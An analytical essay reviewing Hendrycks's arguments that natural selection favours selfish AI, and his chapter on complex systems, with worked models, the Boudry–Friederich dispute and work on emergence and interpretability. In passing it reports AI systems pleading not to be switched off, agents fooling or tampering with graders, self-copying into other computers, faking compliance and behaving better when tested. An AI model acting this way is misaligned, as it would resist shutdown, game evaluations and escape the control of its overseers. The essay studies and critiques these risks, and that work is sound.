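This definition of selfishness does not involve motives. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes infected ants climb blades of grass, where sheep eat them and become its next hosts, but it does not intend to harm the ants. An AI system could likewise be selfish without knowing what a person is. In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers in the name of efficiency. Hendrycks also mentions systems that win human allies by pleading not to be switched off.

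Step 3 is partly true by definition, since whatever spreads its own information best will become more common, but the part about harming others is not. A translation program can spread because it translates well, which benefits its users. Hendrycks also uses a broad notion of harm. If automating a job is selfish, then a spreadsheet that replaces a clerk is selfish too, and a future "dominated by selfish behaviour" could mean anything from ordinary layoffs to machines that nobody can turn off.

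Selfishness in this sense doesn't rule out cooperation either. In some chains of bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. The others are its clones, so its information still spreads.

Hendrycks's main illustration is a population of foxes that share all their food. Suppose 5% of them start stealing, and thieves are twice as likely to survive a famine. If the cubs inherit the habit, thieves will make up 9.5% of the next generation and 63% after five famines. Whether stealing spreads therefore depends on the environment, since it brings little advantage in years of plenty and, as Hendrycks notes, the other foxes may punish it.

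### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price derived an equation in the 1970s that describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_ω(Δz)

The **Price equation** is an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait, z̄, into a selection part and a transmission part. The selection part, Cov(ω, z), is the covariance between the trait, z, and relative fitness, ω, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The transmission part, E_ω(Δz), is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

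Suppose an opaque AI model, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, accounts for 10% of deployments and spreads 1.5 times as fast as the rest. Developers then replace 30% of its copies with a transparent version.

| | Start | After spreading | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque copies | 10 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Other copies | 90 | 90 | 94.5 |
| Opaque share | 10% | 14.3% | 10% |

To put this into the equation, let z be 1 for an opaque copy and 0 for any other. Average fitness is 1.05, so the relative fitness of the opaque model is 1.5/1.05, or 1.43. The selection part is 0.1 × 1.43 − 0.1, or 0.043. The transmission part is −0.3 × 0.143, or −0.043. The two parts cancel, so the share stays at 10%.

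If developers corrected only 20% of the copies in each generation, the opaque model's share of deployments would rise towards 40%. If they corrected more than a third, the opaque model would die out. With no corrections, it would make up 87% of deployments after ten generations.

The equation fits all these cases because it is true of any population, whatever happens. If customers distrusted the opaque model and it spread only 0.8 times as fast as the rest, its share would fall to 8.2% without corrections, and the equation would still hold. The equation alone is therefore not enough to predict how AI will evolve, which requires knowing which models people will copy and how they will change them.

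Hendrycks acknowledges that the equation doesn't explain why a trait helps its owner spread, but he writes that it allows us to predict what happens when Lewontin's conditions apply. That prediction requires already knowing each variant's future fitness and how faithfully copies will inherit the trait. The example also shows that meeting the retention condition isn't enough for a trait to spread. Hendrycks requires only some similarity between generations, and 70% of the opaque copies keep the trait, yet it doesn't become more common.

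### Parts that spread at the expense of the whole

Selection can act on genes, organisms and groups at the same time, and may favour different traits at each level. Mitochondria, the structures that power cells, have their own genes, which pass only from mother to child. In some species these genes make their carriers produce more daughters. This helps the mitochondrial genes spread but can leave too few males to pass on the rest of the genome.

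An invented example with two companies shows how selection at different levels can favor opposite behaviors. Each company runs 100 AI agents, some of which share their computing time while others hoard it. Hoarders finish more of their own tasks, so managers copy them 1.25 times as often as sharers. But sharing makes the whole company more productive, so company A, where most agents share, doubles its number of agents, while company B does not grow.

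| | Sharers before | Sharers after | Agents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80% | 76% | 200 |
| Company B | 20% | 17% | 100 |
| Both together | 50% | 56% | 300 |

The proportion of sharers falls within both companies but rises overall. When the Price equation is applied with companies as the individuals, the selection term is about +10 percentage points because the company with more sharers grew. The transmission term is about −4 because hoarders spread inside both companies. The overall gain cannot last if the managers keep copying hoarders, since sharers will eventually become rare in company A too.

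Hendrycks uses the term **intrasystem goal conflict** for conflicts between the interests of a system's parts that distort how the whole system works. He expects it in AI systems that divide a goal among sub-agents, because the sub-agents may put their own parts of the goal first. His other examples include gut bacteria that harm their host after antibiotics, and the power struggles at OpenAI. Elon Musk left after one struggle, several employees left after another to found Anthropic, and the board tried to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

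These cases have less in common than Hendrycks suggests. The mitochondrial conflict arises because some genes reproduce by a different route from the rest. OpenAI's disputes were between people over who should run the company, and did not require selection. A sub-agent that exists for one task and leaves no copies cannot evolve, even if it behaves badly.

A Darwinian version is still easy to imagine. Suppose a software company uses several AI testers and copies those whose products ship soonest. Because lenient testers approve products fastest, they spread, and quality falls. The company could prevent this by judging testers on the faults customers later find.

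### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They think Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". In steps 1 and 2, the term covers any process that meets the conditions, including a farmer choosing which dogs to breed. But the support for step 3 comes from animals like liver flukes and lions, which evolved without anyone choosing which of them would breed.

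Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, largely by killing aggressive animals or not letting them breed. Developers decide which AI systems to release and which to abandon, so they could select for docility in the same way. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this guarantees safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

Boudry and Friederich report that Hendrycks considered the distinction in an appendix to his 2023 paper but set it aside on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is a fair point about Lewontin's conditions, which hold regardless of who does the selecting. But the argument concerns the sign of the selection term in the Price equation, which a breeder can change by rejecting disobedient models.

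Hendrycks comes close to conceding this in the book when he proposes to "select against AIs with the most harmful selfish behaviors" and in favour of those that faithfully help people, which amounts to breeding. He also proposes reducing competitive pressure, so that the environment shapes AI more than natural selection does. That contrast is confused, because selection is an environment favouring some variants over others.

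Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that competition need not force developers to breed dangerous systems. Both industries became safer over the decades despite commercial pressure. Competition can favour safety when customers, regulators and courts reward it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, for example, exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

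They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. They point out that crop breeders also worked for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. Some of the breeders' potatoes turned out to be poisonous, however. A bigger difference may be that passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash, while users may stay with an AI system that harms other people, or that harms the users themselves too slowly for them to notice.

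### The dispute of 2026

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels resumed the argument in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They want to prevent ecosystem scenarios and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, recommend complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

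They also doubt that breeding is safe. Farmers select cattle for traits unrelated to control, such as the taste of their milk, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might affect whether people can control them. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. This is a weak comparison, because a chess program can only choose moves.

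Boudry has a better answer to the worry that users, hobbyists and criminals all select AI systems for different purposes. Dog breeding was never centralised either, and it produced many kinds of dog rather than a single vicious one. A criminal who adapts an AI system for fraud is breeding it for a human purpose, so although the system may do great harm, it is still under human control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to detect. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 10,000 uses. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then use the model a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

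Boudry and Friederich also object that deception cannot explain where an AI system's selfishness came from, because a system that hides selfish motives from developers must already have them. But selection can favour deceptive behaviour without any motive. If testers copy whatever looks safe, they will copy both safe models and models that only look safe. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce this kind of deception, but argues that the deception would have to help models spread over many generations, whereas AI companies currently retrain models that deceive.

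Everyone in the dispute agrees that AI systems should not evolve without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Müller and colleagues compare imperfect attempts to stop such systems to antibiotics, which kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry expects something more like the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe, and he thinks well-behaved AI systems would help the defenders. His comparison is reassuring only if defences improve at least as fast as feral systems do.

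### Individuals, generations and variants

Counting offspring requires knowing what an individual is. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a famous problem about fluid flow. If they all used one model, they could count as 10,000 individuals or as one. A biologist could also treat a prompt, a product line or a whole company as the individual, and each choice would give a different measure of fitness.

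AI systems also inherit traits less neatly than animals, which get their genes from their parents. An AI company can borrow ideas from every competitor at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent become tangled and engineers make large changes by design. They argue that AI would be a marginal case under the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's account, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features.

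In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks partly answers this objection by pointing out that retention does not require reproduction and that the Price equation needs only some similarity between one version and the next. This supports using the equation, but not comparing AI systems with animals. The results still depend on which unit one counts, and the lions and liver flukes are drawn from the clearest cases of evolution.

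*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that also create a new, clearly defined unit of selection. It is much harder to establish that the second kind has happened with AI, though the first plainly has. Rana and Singh (2026) raise a similar difficulty for regulators in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, since regulators would need measurable thresholds to decide when an AI system is evolvable enough to need special controls.

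The length of a generation matters as much. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime. If a generation is a new flagship model and a company releases four a year, there would be only 320 generations in 80 years. Agents that rewrite their own code could go through generations much faster, but each generation may change much less.

Selection also requires multiple variants. Hendrycks expects many AI systems, because specialised models suit different customers and a profitable leader attracts competitors. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, but thousands of others adapt them. Selection is weaker when there are few variants, but adding more brings diminishing returns. If a trait follows a bell curve, the best of 5 variants will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and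 the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by the economists Lo and Zhao (2026), models agents that generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the agents adapt faster than they would through natural selection alone, and testing more variants always speeds this up. But if the test measures the wrong thing, testing more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual outcomes rather than test scores.

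This complicates Boudry and Friederich's view that natural selection will matter less if intelligent systems direct their own evolution. They may be right, but deliberate selection with a bad test can also be dangerous.

### Could selection favour helping people?

In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks argues that although cooperation also evolves, selection would not necessarily produce AI systems that help people, because returning favours makes sense only while people have something to offer. People, for example, cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. He adds that hoping more intelligent systems will become more moral means assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AI systems would act on them.

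A formal model supports his point about favours but adds a reason for hope. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares an "aligned" AI instance, which spends some of its resources on a service to people, with a "self-directed" one, which spends everything on copying itself. If helping people benefits every AI lineage equally, the self-directed instances free ride and the aligned ones die out.

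Alignment can survive if people reward it selectively. Copies of the same AI model share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but if people prefer to restore the copies that helped them, it also protects the lineage from being wiped out by such a fault.

These invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. In nine generations out of ten, self-directed instances double and aligned ones multiply by 1.6. In the tenth, a fault disables everything, and people restore 80% of the aligned instances but only 10% of the self-directed ones. The table shows a lineage's average long-run growth if its mixture of aligned and self-directed instances stays constant.

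| Share of instances that help people | Average growth per generation |
|---|---|
| None | × 1.48 |
| 37% | × 1.57 |
| All | × 1.49 |

Selection favours a lineage in which about 37% of instances help. That share falls to zero if more than 29% of the self-directed instances recover while 80% of the aligned ones still do. This could happen if people restore the wrong instances or AI systems learn to restore themselves.

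Lo and Zhao find thresholds of both kinds and explain how a population could cross them. AI systems may invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a small fraction of them. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefit. The amount of helping that selection favours may also be too little for humanity to survive. But if AI systems can't restore themselves, human decline weakens them too, and in the model they cannot drive the human population to zero.

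In the same model, weak penalties fail to deter self-directed behaviour, while very strong ones make it worthwhile for systems to fake compliance or evade control. If people secure good behaviour only by restricting which systems can operate, that behaviour erodes once the restrictions end.

In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), Brennan, Lo and Zhao apply similar reasoning to agents that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In their example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. A lineage whose copies all choose the task disappears the first time the environment rewards following the rule.

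If only the copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce, the lineage that grows fastest over the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct. A lineage with a 95/5 split would shrink by about 13% per generation relative to that one. Selection in this model favours good conduct in proportion to how often the environment rewards it, so a society that rarely rewards good conduct should expect to see little of it.

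### From the 2023 paper to the book

In the textbook, Hendrycks kept the core of his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, along with its references to liver flukes and bacteria and its comparison between chemistry and alchemy. The textbook's section on evolution is much shorter than the paper and mostly more cautious.

| Topic | 2023 paper | Book's section on evolution |
|---|---|---|
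| Main conclusion | The most influential AI agents will probably be selfish | The stronger the selection, the more selfishness to expect |
| Price equation | Described in words in the main argument | Written out and explained |
| People and AI | AI will surpass people in speed, learning and ability to copy itself | Mostly competition among AI systems |
| Levels of selection | Evolution does not work for the good of the species | Parts of a system may also undermine the whole |
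| Moral AI | Three assumptions behind the hope | Left out |
| Remedies | Long discussion of incentives, artificial consciences and institutions | Less competition and better selection criteria |

In the paper, Hendrycks writes that there "will likely be" many useful AI systems. The book quotes the same passage with the wording "could also be", perhaps from another version of the paper. On the book's website, *Collective Action Problems* uses softer language still, saying that generalized Darwinism "may also provide a useful lens". But the chapter still concludes that Darwinian forces "strongly favor" selfish traits.

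The book also corrects the paper's claim that kin selection works only when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness. In the book's version of Hamilton's rule, the ratio must be smaller than relatedness.

One addition weakens the argument. Hendrycks describes OpenAI's move to a capped-profit structure and Anthropic's turn to commercial products as results of evolutionary pressure. He then notes that no actual selection took place, because the companies changed in anticipation of losing to less cautious competitors. The earlier game-theoretic models of races explain how people look ahead and respond to incentives in this way, without any evolution.

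Boudry and Friederich's objection appeared in September 2024, months after the book went online. The book stresses that selection is strong, which partly answers the objection, but strong selection by a careful breeder would make AI systems more docile. Hendrycks would need to show that the market rewards selfishness in AI systems more than developers and regulators penalise it.

### Selection among today's models

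Hendrycks warned in a 2023 paper that AI systems might spread by telling people what they wanted to hear. Some recent events look like selection for such traits. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Early tests had suggested that users liked the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days after complaints. Much as in the example of the opaque model, user ratings favoured the trait and the developer then corrected it.

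Hendrycks also predicted that emotional attachment would make people reluctant to switch AI systems off. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users objected so strongly that the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so attachment prolonged the model's use by about six months. OpenAI controlled the model's availability throughout, so the case resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild.

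Boudry thinks selection currently makes AI systems obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of sycophancy. He cites an argument that competition has led companies to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. Those scores are weaker evidence of alignment if models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested, as they did in Chupilkin's experiment on war.

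AI systems have also begun to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems did so without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which they broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but warn that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, feral AI systems would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive long enough to compete. Most computer viruses, by contrast, copy themselves without changing, so selection has no differences to act on.

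Evolution has gone further inside laboratories. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model to rewrite the code of AI agents and then tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

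The quality of such tests may be the more immediate problem. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation of about 1,200 agents, many of which spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. A developer who used grades from such a system to decide which agents to copy could select for agents that cheat.

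## What makes a system complex, and whether neural networks and societies qualify

In Chapter 5, Hendrycks argues that neural networks, AI companies and governments are all complex systems, like ant colonies, brains and the weather. In such systems, as in evolution, many interacting parts can produce results nobody planned. If he is right, studying an AI system part by part will miss much of what matters about its behaviour.

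### Bicycles, gases and ant colonies

People can understand some systems by tracing how one part acts on the next. A bicycle's pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the wheel, so the gearing and pedaling speed determine the bicycle's speed. A sealed box of gas has about 10²³ particles, too many to trace, but they are independent enough for averages to describe the gas. Heating it from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%, whatever each particle does. Hendrycks calls both methods **reductionist** because they treat a system as the sum of its parts.

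Neither method works well for an ant colony. The ants affect each other too irregularly for anyone to trace a mechanism, and too strongly for averages to describe the colony well. A hundred army ants will walk in circles until they die, but tens of thousands together behave like a single intelligent animal. Ants build bridges out of their own bodies, and some colonies return to food sources after months or years, although a single ant's memory lasts a few days at most.

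Hendrycks's working definition of a **complex system** is a set of many interconnected parts whose collective features cannot in practice be derived from studying the parts separately. **Emergence** is the appearance of system-wide features that no single part has. Pressure is an emergent feature of a gas, since no single molecule has a pressure, but physicists can derive it from the molecules' motion. Emergence is therefore not enough to make a system complex, because the emergent features must also be hard to derive.

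### Complexity and understanding

The definition compares the whole with its parts in isolation, so even simple systems can meet it. A bicycle chain reveals little about cycling unless one also knows what it connects to. Some systems that look complex have short explanations once the connections are included. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of flocking, which arises from three simple rules that nobody could learn from a lone bird: each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to the group.

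The words "in practice" make complexity depend on who is studying the system and when. Hendrycks accepts this and gives the example of superconductivity, the ability of some very cold materials to conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists discovered it in 1911 but could not explain it until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed that the electrons form pairs. Superconductivity then went from complex to simple because physicists could treat the pairs as its basic parts.

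Calling a neural network complex therefore partly describes the state of research. Hendrycks writes that complex systems could still have mechanistic explanations if we understood them well enough. This is hard to reconcile with his unqualified statement that the reductionist approach "cannot fully describe neural networks", a claim that a discovery like the one in 1957 could overturn.

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, take almost the opposite view of emergence. For them, a system has emergent properties when a shorter description can predict its behaviour without the small-scale details. This is why engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics. If nobody could describe a language model's behaviour without tracking billions of numbers, Hendrycks would take that as a sign of complexity, but Krakauer and colleagues would see a reason to doubt that anything had emerged.

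### The seven hallmarks

Because complexity is a matter of degree, Hendrycks also lists seven typical features of complex systems. He says neural networks have all of them.

| Hallmark | Evidence from neural networks | Evidence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Larger language models can translate and do arithmetic | Brand identity and company culture |
| Feedback and nonlinearity | Slight noise can make a network misclassify a cat | Successful projects attract more funding |
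| Self-organization | Nobody plans which neurons do what | Staff propose their own projects |
| Self-organized criticality | Some abilities appear suddenly | Breakthroughs follow slow progress |
| Distributed functionality | Many neurons help to detect each feature | Work continues when people leave |
| Scalable structure | Errors fall predictably as models grow | None given |
| Adaptive behaviour | Models learn from examples in a prompt | Strategy changes with customers and rules |

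The evidence varies greatly in quality. Nonlinearity is a mathematical fact about neural networks, which apply a nonlinear function between layers. Researchers have also measured how networks' errors change with their size and how many neurons take part in a task.

Other hallmarks describe neural networks more loosely. Hendrycks compares training to self-organization because no plan assigns roles to the neurons. But ants in a colony organize themselves by responding only to what is near them, while training adjusts every connection in a network to reduce a single measure of error that people chose. Krakauer and colleagues add that a trained network takes much of its structure from its data, so its abilities do not arise from simple parts the way a crystal's properties do.

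Adaptive behaviour is also very common. Honeybees keep their hives at 32–36°C by fanning their wings and fetching water, but a thermostat can hold a temperature steady too.

The hallmarks of complexity would fit a chain of bakeries as well as an AI lab, since the chain has a culture, changes its products to suit customers, and keeps running when a baker resigns. Societies also easily meet the working definition, because nobody can derive inflation from one shopper's habits. Most large human organisations are complex in this sense, so calling AI companies complex does little to distinguish them from other organisations.

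One of Hendrycks's examples of distributed functionality is more like the gas than a complex system. At a village fair in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. No individual needed to be that accurate, but the result is a simple average of separate guesses, and Hendrycks says complex systems are hard to analyze with that statistical method.

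The hallmarks can also lead to opposite predictions. Losing a few parts should make little difference to a system with distributed functions, but a tiny disturbance can have large effects in a system near a critical point. Someone who knew only that a system had both hallmarks could not predict whether a small fault would matter. Hendrycks draws practical safety advice from classifying AI systems as complex, but forecasting how a particular system will behave requires measuring that system.

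### Feedback and the logistic map

Feedback occurs when a system's output affects its later behaviour. Hendrycks illustrates it with the **logistic map**, an equation for how an animal population changes:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the maximum its environment can support, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. A small population grows because 1 − xₙ is close to 1, while a large one shrinks because food runs short.

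The table follows two populations that start at 0.400 and 0.401, with two different growth rates.

| Generation | r = 3.2, start 0.400 | r = 3.2, start 0.401 | r = 3.8, start 0.400 | r = 3.8, start 0.401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| 5 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.391 | 0.236 |
| 20 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.706 | 0.184 |

At r = 3.2, both populations soon alternate between about 0.513 and 0.799, and the initial difference disappears. At r = 3.8, the difference grows until knowing one population doesn't help predict the other. This sensitivity to starting conditions is called **chaos**. The difference grows by about 50% per generation on average, so measuring the starting population 1,000 times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 16 generations.

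Hendrycks correctly says that chaos begins when r rises above about 3.57, but not every higher value produces chaos. At r = 3.83, for example, the population settles into a regular three-generation cycle.

The logistic map, which has one variable and a one-line rule, shows that a system can be unpredictable without being complex. Even the chaotic version is partly predictable, since both populations stay between 0.18 and 0.95.

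We can also learn little about AI from the map until somebody shows that AI development follows a similar equation. Hendrycks's main example of feedback in AI is that automated operations run too fast for people and so require more automation. That loop would push steadily towards the autonomous economy of Chapter 7, and the worry about it does not depend on chaos.

### Critical points and grokking

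A system is at a **critical point** when it is balanced between two kinds of behaviour, so that a small event can have effects of any size. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out below the critical point and grows out of control above it. A pile of sand has a critical slope, at which one more grain may move nothing or start an avalanche. In **self-organized criticality**, a system reaches its critical point without outside control, as the sandpile does when grains keep falling. The reactor is a poor example because its operators hold it at the critical point.

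Physicists class the freezing of water, another of Hendrycks's examples, as a first-order transition rather than a critical point, because ice and water coexist and the water gives off heat as it freezes. A very cold bottle of beer can freeze all at once when someone knocks it because the liquid is already below its freezing point and needs only a first crystal. Water's critical point is at about 374°C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears.

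Hendrycks's evidence from AI is **grokking**, in which a network learns to handle new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. He misdescribes it as a network's ability to work accurately on "general, random datasets". In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of a table of division problems, in a form of arithmetic that uses only 97 numbers, and tested it on the rest. The network got its training examples almost perfectly right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of solving the others until 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to master them.

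Hendrycks presents this as an ability that switched on as a network was "scaled up", but the network had about 400,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) throughout, and only the training became longer. The change also looks more sudden on a chart that gives each tenfold increase in steps the same width, because the interval from 100,000 to a million steps covers nine-tenths of the training but is no wider than the earlier tenfold increases.

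The delay also depends on the set-up. Power and colleagues found that with more training examples, performance on old and new examples usually improved together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data. Grokking is therefore weak evidence that neural networks are complex systems like ant colonies.

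Even piles of grain do not always organise themselves to a critical point. In 1996 Vidar Frette and colleagues reported that piles of long rice grains had avalanches of all sizes, as the theory predicts, but piles of rounder grains did not. Hendrycks applies the theory to AI research because progress has come in bursts, but bursts can have many causes, such as a new chip or a large investment. To support his explanation, he would need to measure the sizes of many advances, but he names only two.

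### Power laws

Hendrycks defines "scalable structure" as a property that changes out of proportion to size, often by a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. In Kleiber's law, for example, an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to its body mass to the power of 3/4. An elephant five times as heavy as a horse therefore uses about 3.3 times as much energy. Among cities in the same country, one with twice the population of another tends to have about 80% more infrastructure, such as roads and pipes, and about 120% more crime.

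Such rules have exceptions. Hendrycks writes that all mammals have about 1.5 billion heartbeats in a lifetime, but a person whose heart beats 70 times a minute for 75 years has nearly 2.8 billion.

The best evidence from AI is the scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. DeepMind estimated α at 0.34, so a model with ten times as many parameters reduces the middle term by 54% and leaves the other two unchanged. Unlike most of the hallmarks, the equation makes numerical predictions that experiments can check.

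But simple objects also obey power laws. Two cubes with a volume of 1 each have a combined surface area of 12, while one cube with a volume of 2 has a surface area of about 9.5. A cube therefore has scalable structure by Hendrycks's definition, though nobody would call it complex.

Power laws may also be less common than writers on complex systems once thought. Researchers often claimed that the number of links per member follows a power law in most real networks, so that a few members have enormous numbers of links. Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019) and found the strongest kind of evidence for this in only 4%. Their result concerns how links are distributed within a network, so it does not cast doubt on Kleiber's law or on scaling laws for AI.

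When Hendrycks turns to politics, he uses "scalable structure" in a different sense, to mean layers of hierarchy. His examples are local councils below national governments and regional organisers under campaign managers. These examples don't show how any quantity changes with size.

Pairing scaling laws with emergence is also odd, because a smooth law suggests that a larger model differs from a smaller one only in degree. Krakauer and colleagues treat scaling as a baseline and look for emergence where one scaling law breaks down and another replaces it.

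### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Under Hendrycks's different definition, translation is emergent even if models learn it gradually, because no single neuron can translate French. He connects the two meanings by saying that emergent features often "turn on" as a system grows, and gives three-digit arithmetic as an example.

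In results described by Krakauer and colleagues, the share of three-digit additions that models got right rose from 1% to 8% and then to 80% as the models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that jumps like this come mostly from how researchers score the answers. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model that gets each digit right independently with probability p gets a three-digit answer right with probability p³.

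| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last column shows large improvements but no sudden start. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits are not really independent, but they found the same pattern when they tested GPT-3 models on other sums. Performance improved smoothly when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and even the smallest models did better than chance when they used more test questions. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking.

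Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. Hendrycks's book came out later, but its passage on emergence doesn't mention this objection.

The objection makes sudden abilities easier to forecast but doesn't make them harmless. Suppose a cyberattack needs 20 steps in a row to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. The success rate rises steeply even though the model's accuracy at each step improves gradually.

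Later studies found that some sudden jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear once a model's loss falls to a certain level, and that this threshold persists even with continuous measures.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports each side. They trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points and found that on some tasks the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. As models grew, the chance that a copy learned the skill rose gradually.

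Suppose a copy's chance of success is 30% for a small model, 45% for a medium one and 60% for a large one, and that a successful copy scores 90 while a failure scores 0. The average score rises smoothly from 27 to about 41 and then 54, but the most common score is 0 for the first two sizes and 90 for the third. Researchers who train only one model of each size would probably see a jump, and might see it at the wrong size.

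Zhao and colleagues also tested language models on MMLU, a benchmark Hendrycks helped create. They reset part of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways and retrained each version. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, some versions scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. The split remained when they used a continuous measure. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the main difference was whether a version had learned the modest skill of answering in the right format.

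### Can researchers understand a network from its parts?

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models at the moment an ability appeared. They studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each size. One task was to recognise a repeating sequence and continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned this, and the others learned it abruptly, at different points in training.

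In each case, the jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on. One component had learned to look at the previous word and another to copy from earlier text. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the patterns of 16 such components from just after the jump into the version from just before it, and the earlier version gained most of the ability. Here researchers explained sudden emergence by studying a system's parts, although the models were tiny by current standards.

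Hendrycks is pessimistic about reductionist attempts to understand neural networks. He argues that all the neurons in a layer help detect any given feature, so nobody can assign features to particular neurons. In a network that recognises cats, for example, nobody could identify one neuron for whiskers, another for ears and a third for paws. He admits that researchers have had a few successes, but says these required huge efforts.

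*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much less sharing than this. The researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". When they held all but about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons at their average activity, the behaviour was almost preserved. When they instead disabled those 200, it largely disappeared.

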